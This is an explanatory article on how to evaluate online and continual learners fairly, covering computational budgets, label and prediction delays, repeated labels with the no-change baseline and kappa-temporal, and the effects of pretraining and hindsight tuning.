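Ghunaim and colleagues ran their main test on CLOC, a set of 39 million photographs in order of their timestamps. The learner has to work out where each photograph was taken, choosing from 712 locations. The task is hard. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), even conventional training on shuffled photographs gives an accuracy of only 10% to 20% on held-out ones. (Online scores can be higher partly because the same labels recur in quick succession, a problem that *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* examines.)

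The photographs arrived 128 at a time, over nearly 300,000 steps. All methods started from a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet. The baseline was plain replay, which adds 128 random photographs from the buffer to the 128 new ones and makes one update. Ghunaim and colleagues set the stream's speed so that plain replay could just keep up. They then counted the arithmetic operations that each of the other methods needs for training and divided by the count for plain replay.

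ACE needs the same amount of computation as replay because it only changes the training objective, treating new and stored images differently. The other methods need more. Learning without forgetting (LwF) also runs an earlier version of the model, RWalk penalises changes to important weights, and PoLRS trains three copies of the network to adjust its learning rate. MIR uses the extra computation to choose which stored images to replay, and GSS uses it to choose which images to store.

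The table gives online accuracy with two buffer sizes:

| | Relative complexity | 10,000 images stored | 40,000 images stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 18.09% | 20.27% |
| ACE | 1 | 17.53% | 19.42% |
| LwF | 4/3 | 16.87% | 18.69% |
| RWalk | 2 | 14.60% | 16.07% |
| PoLRS | 3 | 12.40% | 13.59% |
| MIR | 5/2 | 11.37% | 11.89% |
| GSS | 6 | 8.01% | 9.10% |

Accuracy falls as the methods' computation increases, with MIR the only exception. A complexity of 4/3 means three updates in every four steps. Buffer size matters much less than speed. Plain replay with a buffer of 10,000 photographs still beat the four most computationally demanding methods with 40,000. PoLRS, which was designed for CLOC, finished almost seven points behind replay.

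### Two controls

These results alone don't show why the methods that need more computation did worse. They may learn well but update too rarely, or they may be poorly suited to this stream.

In the first control, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed replay down to match each rival. To match GSS, for example, replay made six updates on one group of photographs and then skipped the next five groups, so it trained on as few photographs as GSS and its model was just as out of date. Slowed replay did worse than ordinary replay, so skipping does hurt. But it still beat every rival it was matched with, by up to 3.5 points, so the delay can't be the whole explanation. GSS finished 11.2 points behind ordinary replay and at most 3.5 behind the slowed version, so at least 7.7 points of its deficit came from the delay. The rest arose because GSS's extra computation helped less than replay's few extra updates.

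The second control gave every method enough time to train on every arrival. GSS improved to about 18%, roughly twice its score on the fast stream, and RWalk overtook ordinary replay. However, replay is idle for much of the time on such a slow stream. When Ghunaim and colleagues used that time for extra replay updates, replay beat every other method, including RWalk, and led PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. This rules out lack of time as the only reason the more computationally intensive methods did worse. It also shows that comparisons using the ordinary loop can be misleading, since RWalk used twice as much computation as the ordinary replay it beat.

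Replay reached about 35% when given six times its usual computation. Part of that gain may come from fitting the current run of locations more closely. Online accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a learner remembers old material, and several of the losing methods were designed to prevent forgetting.

### Operations, hardware and step size

Counting operations makes the comparison independent of any particular computer, but it is only a rough guide to time because the protocol treats work that can run in parallel the same as work that cannot. PoLRS could train its three copies at once on three processors and finish in about the time one copy takes. Six successive updates cannot run in parallel, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

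A company could also buy more hardware to remove the delay. Ghunaim and colleagues raise this objection and reply that plain replay should then get the same hardware, as in their slow-stream control. This is a fair comparison at equal cost, since replay could also use parallel processors by training on more stored images at a time. But a company that cares more about accuracy than cost might still prefer an expensive method if it were better than replay on a slow stream. None of the expensive methods tested on CLOC beat replay in that setting.

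The steps are also much larger than strict streaming allows. Even the fastest learner must predict the locations of 128 photographs before learning from any of them. For a learner with a complexity of 3, the average lag of four steps is 512 photographs. Prabhu and colleagues processed the same dataset one photograph at a time in their study without a storage limit, while the original CLOC test used 256 per step and took the next test photographs from a different user. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and 20% is not the limit. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* reports almost twice the average accuracy of the earlier methods it compares against, both with a frozen pretrained network and with a model trained from scratch.

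### A fixed budget for each step

A researcher can also give every method the same amount of computation per step instead of making slow methods skip data. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues did this in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) and let the learner store everything. In their largest experiments, the store initially held the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs used to pretrain the network. The stream then added 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 new classes in 20 steps. At each step, the learner could make 400 updates with 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. That was between a quarter and a half of what it had stored, so computation limited how much of the store it could use.

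Methods that needed extra computation got fewer updates. Those that process many images to choose a few got 200, and those that use distillation got 267. The baseline got all 400 and used them to train on randomly chosen stored images, with equal numbers from each class. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat the baseline.

On ImageNet, the best distillation method trailed by about one point in average accuracy, at 54.9% against 55.9% on shuffled data and 64.0% against 64.9% when classes arrived in sequence. On Google Landmarks, a stream of landmark photographs in order of time, it trailed by much more, at 26.4% against 35.7%. The final gap on that stream shrank from 11.4 points with 40 updates per step to 3.9 points with 400, so a shortage of computation explains much of it.

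The one-point differences depend on how one counts computation. Ghunaim and colleagues estimate that distillation takes a third more computation than plain replay, which would allow 300 updates instead of 267. The 33 extra updates might have closed a one-point gap, but are very unlikely to have closed a nine-point gap.

Each step in this study contained between 29,000 and 60,000 images, so it was closer to incremental batch training than to streaming. It still supports the CLOC experiment's conclusion that many continual-learning methods, developed for learners with little storage and plenty of time, do poorly when storage is plentiful and time is short.

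Prabhu and colleagues also tried saving computation by training only the last layer, which allowed three times as many updates. On Google Landmarks, this method finished 23.7 points behind training the whole network when both started from ImageNet weights. The gap shrank to 9.5 points when the starting network had also been pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs.

### DuoCL

Replay set the speed of the stream in Ghunaim's protocol, so it could always keep up. In the DuoCL paper, Arockiaraj and colleagues instead calculate how much computation a particular device has available between arrivals:

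$$F_{avail} = \frac{Pb}{r}$$

Here $P$ is the number of operations per second that the device can use for training, $b$ is the number of images in a mini-batch, and $r$ is the number of images that arrive per second, so a new mini-batch arrives every $b/r$ seconds. If a method needs $F_{req}$ operations to train on each mini-batch, its compute ratio is $\rho = F_{req}/F_{avail}$, and it must skip an average of $\max(0, \rho-1)$ mini-batches per update.

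Suppose a mini-batch of 128 images arrives every second and a device can perform a trillion training operations per second, so its budget is a trillion operations per step. Running ResNet-50 once on those images, without training, takes about 1.05 trillion operations. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per image, and plain replay trains on twice as many images, so it needs about 6.3 trillion. Its compute ratio is 6.3, and it has to skip about five mini-batches for every one it uses.

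DuoCL avoids skipping by learning in two ways at once. Its fast path uses the fact that the network has to process every image anyway to make a prediction. For each mini-batch, this produces a table of features $F_t$, with one row per image. Once the labels arrive, DuoCL puts them in a second table $Y_t$, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and updates two running sums:

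$$G \leftarrow G + F_t^\top F_t, \qquad C \leftarrow C + F_t^\top Y_t$$

These are the sums that make one-pass linear regression exact. The classifier's weights are $W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}C$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Solving for $W$ takes a lot of computation when there are many features, so DuoCL does it only once every $K$ mini-batches. Updating the sums uses at most about 1% of the tightest budget tested.

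The slow path changes the network itself. During each window of $K$ mini-batches, DuoCL saves a random sample of images, and during the next window it trains the network on that sample. The sample size depends on the computation and memory available. If training takes three times as much computation as prediction, and the available computation equals that of one prediction pass, DuoCL can make a single training pass over a third of the images.

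Training changes the network's features and makes the old sums out of date. DuoCL can't recompute them without the old images, so it runs the saved sample through the network before and after training and estimates a matrix $T$ that converts old features into new ones. It then replaces $G$ with $T^\top G T$ and $C$ with $T^\top C$. This would give the same sums as processing every past image again if the new features were exactly a linear function of the old ones, but in practice it is an approximation.

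Arockiaraj and colleagues tested DuoCL with budgets equal to three, two and one prediction passes per mini-batch. At these budgets, plain replay had compute ratios of 2, 3 and 6, and GSS had 12, 18 and 36. The table gives online accuracy with the largest and smallest budgets on two of the four datasets. CLEAR-100 covers 100 kinds of object and scene as their appearance changes over the years. The method aL-SAR saves computation by freezing layers when it can.

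| | CIFAR100, large budget | CIFAR100, small budget | CLEAR-100, large budget | CLEAR-100, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 28.6% | 19.4% | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| ACE | 24.0% | 17.5% | 76.6% | 62.7% |
| aL-SAR | 24.0% | 18.9% | 65.6% | 58.1% |
| PoLRS | 17.5% | 11.1% | 48.7% | 21.2% |
| GSS | 9.7% | 6.1% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| DuoCL | 36.6% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 83.9% |

DuoCL's accuracy hardly changed with the budget. Across all four datasets and three budgets, it beat the best competing method by an average of 9.7 points. The lead was only 0.45 points on CIFAR10 with the largest budget.

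In the 2023 experiments, a learner without enough computation to train on every arrival had to skip some, so the method that needed the least computation usually performed best. DuoCL shows that a learner can make some use of every arrival, even when its budget is too small for a full training step on each one. Its results also weaken the claim that plain replay is the strongest baseline, because ACE outperformed replay on CLEAR-100 at every budget when both used the same amount of computation.

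Most of DuoCL's lead probably comes from the running sums and the pretrained features. The main comparison doesn't include a version with only the fast path, but other experiments do, and in those the slow path added much less than that lead. It added up to 4.0 points on images with artificial noise or altered contrast, and 4.9 points in final accuracy on a version of CIFAR100 with overlapping tasks. It made a negligible difference on a set of bird photographs, and on one set of sketches the frozen version, with only the fast path, was more than a point better.

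DuoCL also beat its frozen version on CLOC, but Arockiaraj and colleagues report no comparison with plain replay on that dataset, and replay might do better there. The running sums count a photograph from the first month as much as one from today, which is a disadvantage when the answers keep changing. In Prabhu and colleagues' study, which set no storage limit, several classifiers that relied on fixed features fell to chance level on CLOC.

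### Labels that arrive late

Both protocols still deliver labels immediately, but a bank may wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, its model learns from older loans, so its prediction for the new loan can change several times before the outcome is known. The evaluator therefore has to decide which prediction to score.

Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020), in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, distinguish the *initial* prediction, made when the example arrives, from the *final* one, made just before its label does. They divide the waiting time into $B$ equal periods and average the accuracy $\Lambda_b$ across them:

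$$\Psi_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{b=0}^{B} \Lambda_b\,\alpha^{-b/B}}{\sum_{b=0}^{B}\alpha^{-b/B}}$$

Here $\Lambda_0$ is the accuracy of the initial predictions. With $\alpha = 1$, every prediction counts equally, which suits a display of bus arrival times that passengers read throughout the wait. A higher $\alpha$ gives early predictions more weight, as one would want when predicting bankruptcy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% to 70% during the wait, the average is 60% with $\alpha = 1$ and 55.7% with $\alpha = 4$.

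The choice can reverse a ranking. In one test, the learner had to predict at least 24 hours ahead whether electricity prices would rise or fall. The No-Change method repeats the last known label. The intermediate scores use $\alpha = 2$.

| | Initial | Intermediate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 64.36% | 62.95% | 71.58% |
| Adaptive random forest | 57.00% | 56.88% | 68.27% |
| Hoeffding tree | 56.93% | 56.82% | 61.59% |
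| No-Change | 49.78% | 51.93% | 85.37% |

No-Change ranked last of seven methods on initial predictions but first on final ones. Ordinary test-then-train evaluation would report the results for final predictions, but a trader who needs a forecast a day ahead can only use the initial ones. On five of the six streams in the study, the best method for initial predictions was not the best for final ones.

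Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how much label delay lowers accuracy on large image streams. At step $t$, their learner predicts the labels of the newest images and then receives the labels of the images from step $t-d$. It can also learn from the unlabelled images in between if its method allows. On CLOC, with 128 photographs per step, the online accuracy of plain replay fell from 20.2% without a delay to 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps, 12.8% with 50 and 11.7% with 100. About half of the drop at 100 steps was already present at 10 steps, a delay of 1,280 photographs.

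More computation recovered only part of this loss, because extra updates on old labels give the learner no information about what has changed since. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 published methods that learn from unlabelled images or adapt the model to them. With equal computation, the best of these generally did no better than plain replay, and often did worse. One reason is that several of the methods need twice as much computation per update, and using the extra computation for more ordinary updates helped more.

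Csaba and colleagues' own method uses the unlabelled images only to decide what to replay. For each new image, the model guesses the label, finds stored images whose true label matches the guess, and favours those that most resemble the new one. Training on these takes no more compute than ordinary replay, apart from a quick comparison of stored features. On Google Landmarks, the method recovered all the accuracy lost to a 10-step delay and 87% of that lost to a 100-step delay. On CLOC, it recovered only 33% and 16%. On a collection of school yearbook portraits, where fashions changed during the stream, it recovered almost none. Choosing stored images more carefully can't help much if none of them resemble the new ones.

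A simpler change also worked on Google Landmarks. Plain replay trains on the newest labelled images together with random stored ones. When Csaba and colleagues replaced the newest images with additional random stored ones, accuracy rose significantly. The newest labelled images are usually the best guide to the next ones if labels arrive promptly, but if labels arrive late, training on those images can make the model fit conditions that have already passed.

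### Predictions that arrive late

Making a prediction also takes time, and on a robot with a single processor it competes with training. The protocols of Ghunaim and DuoCL do not account for this competition. For a moving robot or car, even a correct prediction may be useless by the time it is ready. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) studied this problem in *Towards Streaming Perception*, using detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in street videos. The detectors were trained beforehand and did not learn during the test.

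In an ordinary test, the evaluator compares a detector's output for a frame with the objects in that frame. Li and colleagues compare the objects in each frame with the latest output ready at that moment, even if the detector produced it from a much older frame. At time $t$, they use the latest output $\hat{y}_j$ that was ready at a time $s_j < t$.

Their most accurate detector took 0.7 seconds per frame. The videos had 30 frames per second, so 21 new frames arrived while it processed one, and a car moving at 10 metres per second would have travelled seven metres. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of object detection on a scale from 0 to 100, was 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming one. A detector fast enough to process every frame did no better, scoring 6.0, because it worked on small, coarse images and missed most of the smaller objects.

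The table shows how Li and colleagues improved on these scores:

| | Time per frame | Streaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Detector that keeps up with the video | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best compromise | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| With a rule for when to wait | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| With forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| With forecasting and larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| With unlimited processors (simulated) | – | 20.3 |

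The waiting rule sometimes leaves the detector briefly idle until a new frame arrives. The compromise detector takes about 1.7 frame intervals to process each frame, so if it starts on the latest frame as soon as it is free, that frame may already be most of an interval old. Waiting for a new one reduces the average age of its output from about 3 frames to 2.5.

Forecasting helped most. The system tracks each object across its past outputs, estimates its speed, and reports where it should be now. This made up for some of the delay, so it became worthwhile to use a slower, more accurate detector.

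Adding processors helped, but even with an unlimited number, the score stayed far below the 38.0 of the ordinary test. The system could start work on every frame as it arrived, but each frame still took time to process. The results also depend on the type of processor, so Li and colleagues can simulate other hardware by assigning a running time to each part of the system.

*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends this kind of test to 3D perception, with random delays. Later detectors build the forecast into the network instead of adding it afterwards. *Bend the Clock* (2026) does this for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete frames. Its system, ChronoFuse, directly predicts where objects will be when its output is ready.

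## Can a learner score well without learning much from the stream?

A learner can score well without learning much from the stream. Labels may repeat so often that predicting the previous one works well, the model may have learned most of what it knows before the stream began, or the researcher may have chosen the model's settings after seeing the whole stream.

### Repeated labels

The best-known example is Electricity, a set of 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The label is UP or DOWN, depending on how the price compares with its average over the previous 24 hours, and 58% of the labels are DOWN. If the labels were independent, two in a row would match with probability $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 \approx 0.51$. But Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that always repeating the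 last label is 85% accurate. Prices tend to stay on one side of their average for hours. With 85% of labels matching the one before, the average run of identical labels lasts about seven records, or three and a half hours.

This rule, called *no-change*, ignores the inputs. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) compared it with 16 published results on Electricity. Only six were better, and one of those was tested on only part of the data.

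Repeated labels can also make a useless drift detector look good. Žliobaitė considers a classifier that predicts the most common label since its last restart and restarts at random moments. If it never restarts, it always predicts DOWN and scores 58% on Electricity. If it restarts after every example, it becomes the no-change rule and scores 85%. The more often it restarts, the better it does, although the restarts have nothing to do with drift. A high score on Electricity is therefore weak evidence that a method detects drift well.

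Other popular streams have the same problem. No-change scores about 95% on Forest Covertype, where neighbouring plots of land tend to have the same kind of trees, and 99% on a set of network intrusions that come in long bursts. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the effect of order in a dataset of poker hands. No-change scores 43% on the original file, as one would expect from independent hands, but 75% on the version distributed with MOA, a software package for stream learning, because the hands are in a different order.

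### Kappa-temporal

A simple correction is to measure how much better a learner does than no-change. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, define the *kappa-temporal* statistic as

$$\kappa_{per} = \frac{p - p_{per}}{1 - p_{per}}$$

where $p$ is the learner's accuracy and $p_{per}$ is the accuracy of no-change. A perfect learner scores 1 and no-change scores 0. A positive value is the share of no-change's errors that the learner avoids.

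Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, provide recent accuracies for a worked example. On Electricity, no-change scored 85.3% and TabFM, a large pretrained model, scored 95.0%. Its kappa-temporal is

$$\frac{0.950 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} = \frac{0.097}{0.147} \approx 0.66$$

An adaptive random forest with 90.0% accuracy has a kappa-temporal of 0.32. HAT, the decision tree that replaces outdated branches, has 83.9% accuracy but a kappa-temporal of about −0.10, which means it did worse than no-change. Cohen's kappa doesn't show this because it corrects only for chance agreement, and no-change itself has a Cohen's kappa of about 0.70 on Electricity.

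Kappa-temporal can mislead when one class is rare. In a dataset of ozone levels in Texas, 97% of days are normal. Always predicting "normal" is right 97% of the time, and the no-change classifier is right about 94% of the time. Always predicting "normal" therefore gets a kappa-temporal of about 0.5, although its Cohen's kappa is 0. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend taking the geometric mean of the two statistics, with negative values counted as zero, so that a learner has to do well on both. MOA now offers the no-change classifier and kappa-temporal, according to MOA's *temporal dependency in classification*.

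Kappa-temporal also accounts for only the simplest kind of repetition, in which a label matches the one just before it. The Rialto dataset comes from webcam photographs of ten buildings in Venice, with one example per building from each photograph. No-change scores 0% on it, so kappa-temporal equals plain accuracy. If the buildings always come in the same order, a rule that repeats the label from ten steps earlier would never be wrong and would get a perfect kappa-temporal score.

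Repeated labels may also affect which kind of learner scores better. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* found that trees updated after every example generally did worse than trees rebuilt from stored data every 50 examples. Rebuilding from just the last 250 examples was enough to do better overall. The updating trees were clearly better on Electricity, Forest Covertype and a set of garden objects, which the paper links partly to repeated labels. A tree that updates immediately has always seen the last label, while a rebuilt tree may be up to 50 examples behind.

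### A classifier that ignores the pictures

Large image streams have repeated labels too. People upload several photographs of the same place in a row, so the previous label is often a good guess for the next one. Hammoud and colleagues measured this effect in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* with a *blind classifier*, which ignores the image and predicts the most common of the last $K$ labels. On Google Landmarks, which has 10,788 classes, it was right 50% of the time with $K=1$. On CLOC, where each photograph must be matched with one of about 700 locations, it was right 17% of the time with $K=10$.

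The blind classifier's 17% is close to what trained networks achieve. In the real-time test of Ghunaim and colleagues, plain replay reached 20.27% on CLOC with its larger buffer, and four of the seven methods scored below 17%. However, the blind classifier had an easier task, because it learned each label before the next photograph arrived, while the networks had to predict the locations of 128 photographs before seeing any of their labels. The three-point gap also doesn't measure how much replay learned from the images, because replay and the blind classifier may be right about different photographs.

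Hammoud and colleagues then built *OverAdapt* to exploit repetition. It uses a frozen network pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs and trains only the last layer, always on the newest examples. Its online accuracy was 82% on landmarks and 27% on CLOC. At the end of the stream, its accuracy on held-out photographs from the whole period was only 5% on landmarks and 1% on CLOC.

OverAdapt beats the blind classifier by 32 points on landmarks, so it must be using the pictures. It probably learns to distinguish the few landmarks that people are currently uploading and forgets them when people start uploading others.

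The choice of training examples mattered more than the frozen layers. When the researchers trained every layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet on the newest photographs, it still reached 78% and 24% online and retained 7% and 1%. When they trained it on random photographs from the entire past instead, online accuracy was only 34% and 14%, so the network that forgot nearly everything scored far better on this measure.

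### Testing a little further ahead

To remove the advantage of repetition, Hammoud and colleagues propose *near-future accuracy*. After the model has trained on the example at step $t$, the evaluator tests it on the example at step $t+1+S$ instead of the next one:

$$a_t = \mathbb{1}\left\{f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\right\}$$

Here $f_{\theta_t}$ is the model after step $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. With $S=0$, this is ordinary online accuracy. The researchers choose the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, because the data might change over a longer one. The shift is 256 photographs for landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC.

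The new measure reversed the ranking. On landmarks, the networks trained on the newest photographs lost about 70 points, while those trained on random past photographs scored about the same as before and finished well ahead. When every method had more computation per step, the best was CosineFC, which combines replay with an output layer designed for incremental batch training. It reached 38% on landmarks, where it retained 77%, and 16% on CLOC.

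Hammoud and colleagues conclude that remembering old material and adapting to new material go together. This is plausible for landmarks, since a three-year-old photograph of the Eiffel Tower still helps a learner recognise it today. It is less likely to hold under real drift, when the correct answers change.

Near-future accuracy is nearly the same as online accuracy with delayed labels, because in both cases the model has to predict without the latest labels. In the CLOC experiments of Csaba and colleagues, late labels greatly reduced the accuracy of plain replay. Part of that drop may come from losing the benefit of repeated labels rather than from changes in the photographs.

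### Is it wrong to use the last label?

Repetition is a real feature of these streams, and a learner has good reason to use it. If a tourist has just uploaded nine photographs of the Colosseum to a photo site, the tenth probably shows it too. Žliobaitė and colleagues agree, since under their decision theory the best prediction uses all the available evidence, including earlier labels. They criticize evaluations that ignore repetition and then credit the accuracy it produces to something else, such as a drift detector.

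They also show how to use the last label openly. If a model gives the probability of each class from the inputs alone, it can be corrected for the previous label as follows:

$$P(y_t \mid x_t, y_{t-1}) \propto \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{t-1})}{P(y_t)}\, P(y_t \mid x_t)$$

On Electricity, UP follows UP 83% of the time, although only 42% of all labels are UP. Suppose the last label was UP and the model gives UP a probability of 40% based on the inputs. The corrected weights are $0.40 \times 0.83/0.42 \approx 0.79$ for UP and $0.60 \times 0.17/0.58 \approx 0.18$ for DOWN. Dividing each by their sum gives UP a probability of 82%, so the prediction changes from DOWN to UP. A simpler option is to add the last few labels to the inputs and let the model learn how to use them.

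A learner can score well this way only if labels arrive promptly. When Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet required electricity forecasts at least a day ahead, the no-change classifier, which repeats the latest label it has received, did about as well as random guessing.

The right measure depends on how people will use the system. If users of a photo site confirm each suggested tag immediately, online accuracy gives the share of correct suggestions, and kappa-temporal shows whether the model does better than copying the previous tag. If users confirm their tags in the evening, near-future accuracy is a better guide, with a shift about as long as the delay. The site needs a hold-out test to find out whether the model still recognises a landmark when nobody has uploaded a photo of it for a year.

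### Training before the stream begins

The rules of a streaming test apply only from the first example onwards. Wolfe and Kyrillidis note that these rules make no assumptions about the state of the model before then. A researcher can therefore train a network on a billion photographs for weeks beforehand and still report a single-pass result.

Earlier experiments suggest that this prior training can account for much of the score. In LibContinual's single-pass test, the weakest method with a pretrained network was three times as accurate as the best method without one. Wolfe and Kyrillidis's learner, which starts from random weights, needed a larger buffer to outperform REMIND.

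Freezing a pretrained network preserves what it learned in pretraining but limits what else it can learn. Wolfe and Kyrillidis froze different shares of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned the rest on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and found that final accuracy fell as they froze more. The size of this drop depends on the quality of the pretraining. In Prabhu and colleagues' study of fixed computing budgets, the penalty for training only the last layer shrank by more than half when the network had also been pretrained on Instagram photographs.

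The most extreme cases are the tabular foundation models that Verma and colleagues tested in 2026. Developers train such a model once on a huge number of artificial tables, and its weights don't change during the stream. Each prediction is based on the new input and the most recent labelled examples, up to 1,000 in this study. One of these models, TabFM, was the most accurate of 16 methods on eight of the nine streams. Its accuracy averaged 86.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best method without pretraining.

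These models still need examples from the stream, but some streams hardly require new ones. Verma and colleagues tested this by updating the stored examples of one model, TabICL, less often:

| Stored examples updated after every | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 81.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Smart meters | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Loan applicants, abrupt drift | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
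| Artificial rules, recurring drift | 76.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

The weather stream has one example per day, and the model has to determine whether it rained. Updating the memory every 1,000 days, or less than once in two and a half years, lowered accuracy by only one point. A high score on this stream is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps up with new data. In the smart-meter stream, the model has to identify a household from a day's electricity use. Accuracy there fell by almost 20 points, so recent examples matter.

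Verma and colleagues also tried a simple method without pretraining that compares each new input with stored examples and gives the most similar ones the most weight. It averaged 71.7%, about 15 points below TabFM. Much of TabFM's advantage thus comes from how it interprets examples, which it learned in pretraining before the stream began.

Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. TabPFN and Drift-Resilient TabPFN have the same size and architecture, but Drift-Resilient TabPFN was pretrained on artificial data that change over time. It averaged 83.8%, compared with 80.5% for the original, and scored 13 points higher on smart meters. It also received information about when each example arrived, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

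Further training on the stream added little if any accuracy. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned TabICL on the first 10,000 examples of Electricity and, separately, on the first 7,500 of the loan stream, then tested it on the rest of each stream. They tried only one training budget and these two streams, so longer training might still help.

Pretrained models also avoid part of the usual memory limit. TabFM stores at most 1,000 examples, but its 1.64 billion weights take up about 6.6 GB. It needed 167 milliseconds per example on a GPU, while HAT needed 0.32 milliseconds on a CPU.

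On image streams, a high score can also come from pretraining. A network pretrained on Instagram may have been trained on thousands of pictures of the Eiffel Tower before the tower first appears in a landmark stream. To check for this, evaluators can run a simple classifier, such as nearest class mean, on the same frozen features. If it scores almost as high as the new method, most of the method's score comes from the features.

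### Settings chosen in hindsight

Most learners have settings such as a learning rate, a memory size or a threshold for detecting drift. Researchers often run a learner on the same stream with many settings and report the best result. Even if each run makes only a single pass, the researcher has gone through the stream many times to choose the settings, which a deployed system could not do. The 2026 memory benchmark selected configurations this way.

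Luck alone can raise the best score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of the 20 will then be about 0.9 points above the average. The best score can rise further because some settings really do suit a particular stream better, but nobody could have known which ones beforehand.

Verma and colleagues measured how much hindsight can help on a small artificial stream. They varied the number of stored examples from 50 to 1,000 and recorded accuracy around an abrupt drift. A small memory discards outdated examples quickly, while a large one gives better predictions when the data isn't changing.

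| Memory size | Nearest neighbours | TabPFN | TabICL | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 74.0% | 80.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| Always 1,000 | 71.8% | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Best fixed size, in hindsight | 76.6% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Best size at each stage, in hindsight | 80.8% | 84.8% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Chosen during the stream | 76.4% | 82.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |

A researcher who had chosen a memory size of 1,000 examples in advance would have reported 81.1% for TabICL. Choosing the best fixed size afterwards raises this to 87.8%, a bigger gain than many papers report for a new method. But these results come from one stream and one random seed. They also cover the period around a drift, when memory size matters most, so the effect on a whole stream could be much smaller.

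The usual remedy is to tune on an initial portion of the stream and test on the rest. *AIBL* (2026), which presents a memory-based learner, reserves 35,312 of the 45,312 Electricity examples for testing and chooses the memory settings by validation. This is easy and keeps the test examples out of tuning, but the beginning of a stream may not resemble the rest. If the beginning contains no drift, tuning will favour a large memory, which adapts slowly when drift occurs later. In the artificial stream, TabICL took 60 examples to recover most of its accuracy with a memory of 50, and about 600 with a memory of 1,000.

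Researchers can also tune on streams other than the ones they test on. For the paper on time-neutralising trees, Gower-Winter and Krempl tried 100 configurations on five artificial streams and fixed the settings before running the 24 real and semi-real ones. This keeps test data from leaking into the tuning. But artificial streams may lack features such as repeated labels, and the researchers acknowledge that one of their settings, which controls how readily the tree discards old data, can end up too cautious.

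A third possibility is to let the learner adjust its own settings during the stream. The method in the last row of the table does this by choosing among all the memory sizes. For TabICL and TabFM, it did better than the best fixed size chosen in hindsight, because the best size changes after a drift. For the other two models, it made almost no difference.

Tuning during the stream takes extra computation, which a fair test has to count. EvoAutoML keeps a population of complete learning procedures and repeatedly modifies the better ones. In Verma and colleagues' main comparison, it averaged 81.0%, while SRP, an ensemble of trees, averaged 80.3%, but EvoAutoML took over four times as long per example. Two other automatic systems averaged 76.3%. PoLRS, which tunes its learning rate, finished well behind plain replay on CLOC.

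None of these remedies helps if a whole field has been tuning on the same data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* reviewed more than 150 papers from two decades and found that they relied on about 15 real datasets. By the end of 2013, more than 70 experiments had used the Electricity dataset. Methods that did well on it were more likely to be published and imitated, so a popular learner's default settings may already suit Electricity, even if the person using it never changed them.

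## How do reinforcement-learning agents and language models fare under streaming conditions?

*Reinforcement learning* is learning from reward by trial and error. A robot learning to walk, for example, reads its joint angles, moves its motors, and gets a reward that depends on how far it traveled. Its data already arrive one step at a time, so evaluators don't have to turn a stored dataset into a stream. The feedback is also prompt, although it is hard to tell from a single reward which of the last hundred movements earned it.

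Streaming reinforcement learning is difficult partly because consecutive observations are nearly identical and the data change as the agent improves. A robot that falls immediately, for example, collects no data on walking. Comparing two agents is also harder than comparing two classifiers, because the agents produce different data streams as soon as their actions differ. Researchers therefore need many runs of each agent.

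The classic algorithms were streaming learners. They estimate the *value* of a situation, which is the total future reward, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. After each step they compute the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $v$ the estimated value and $r_{t+1}$ the reward. Suppose the agent estimated a total reward of 10, received 1, and now estimates 12 more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is $1 + 11.88 - 10 = 2.88$, so the first estimate was too low. The agent raises that estimate and can then discard the step.

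### The stream barrier

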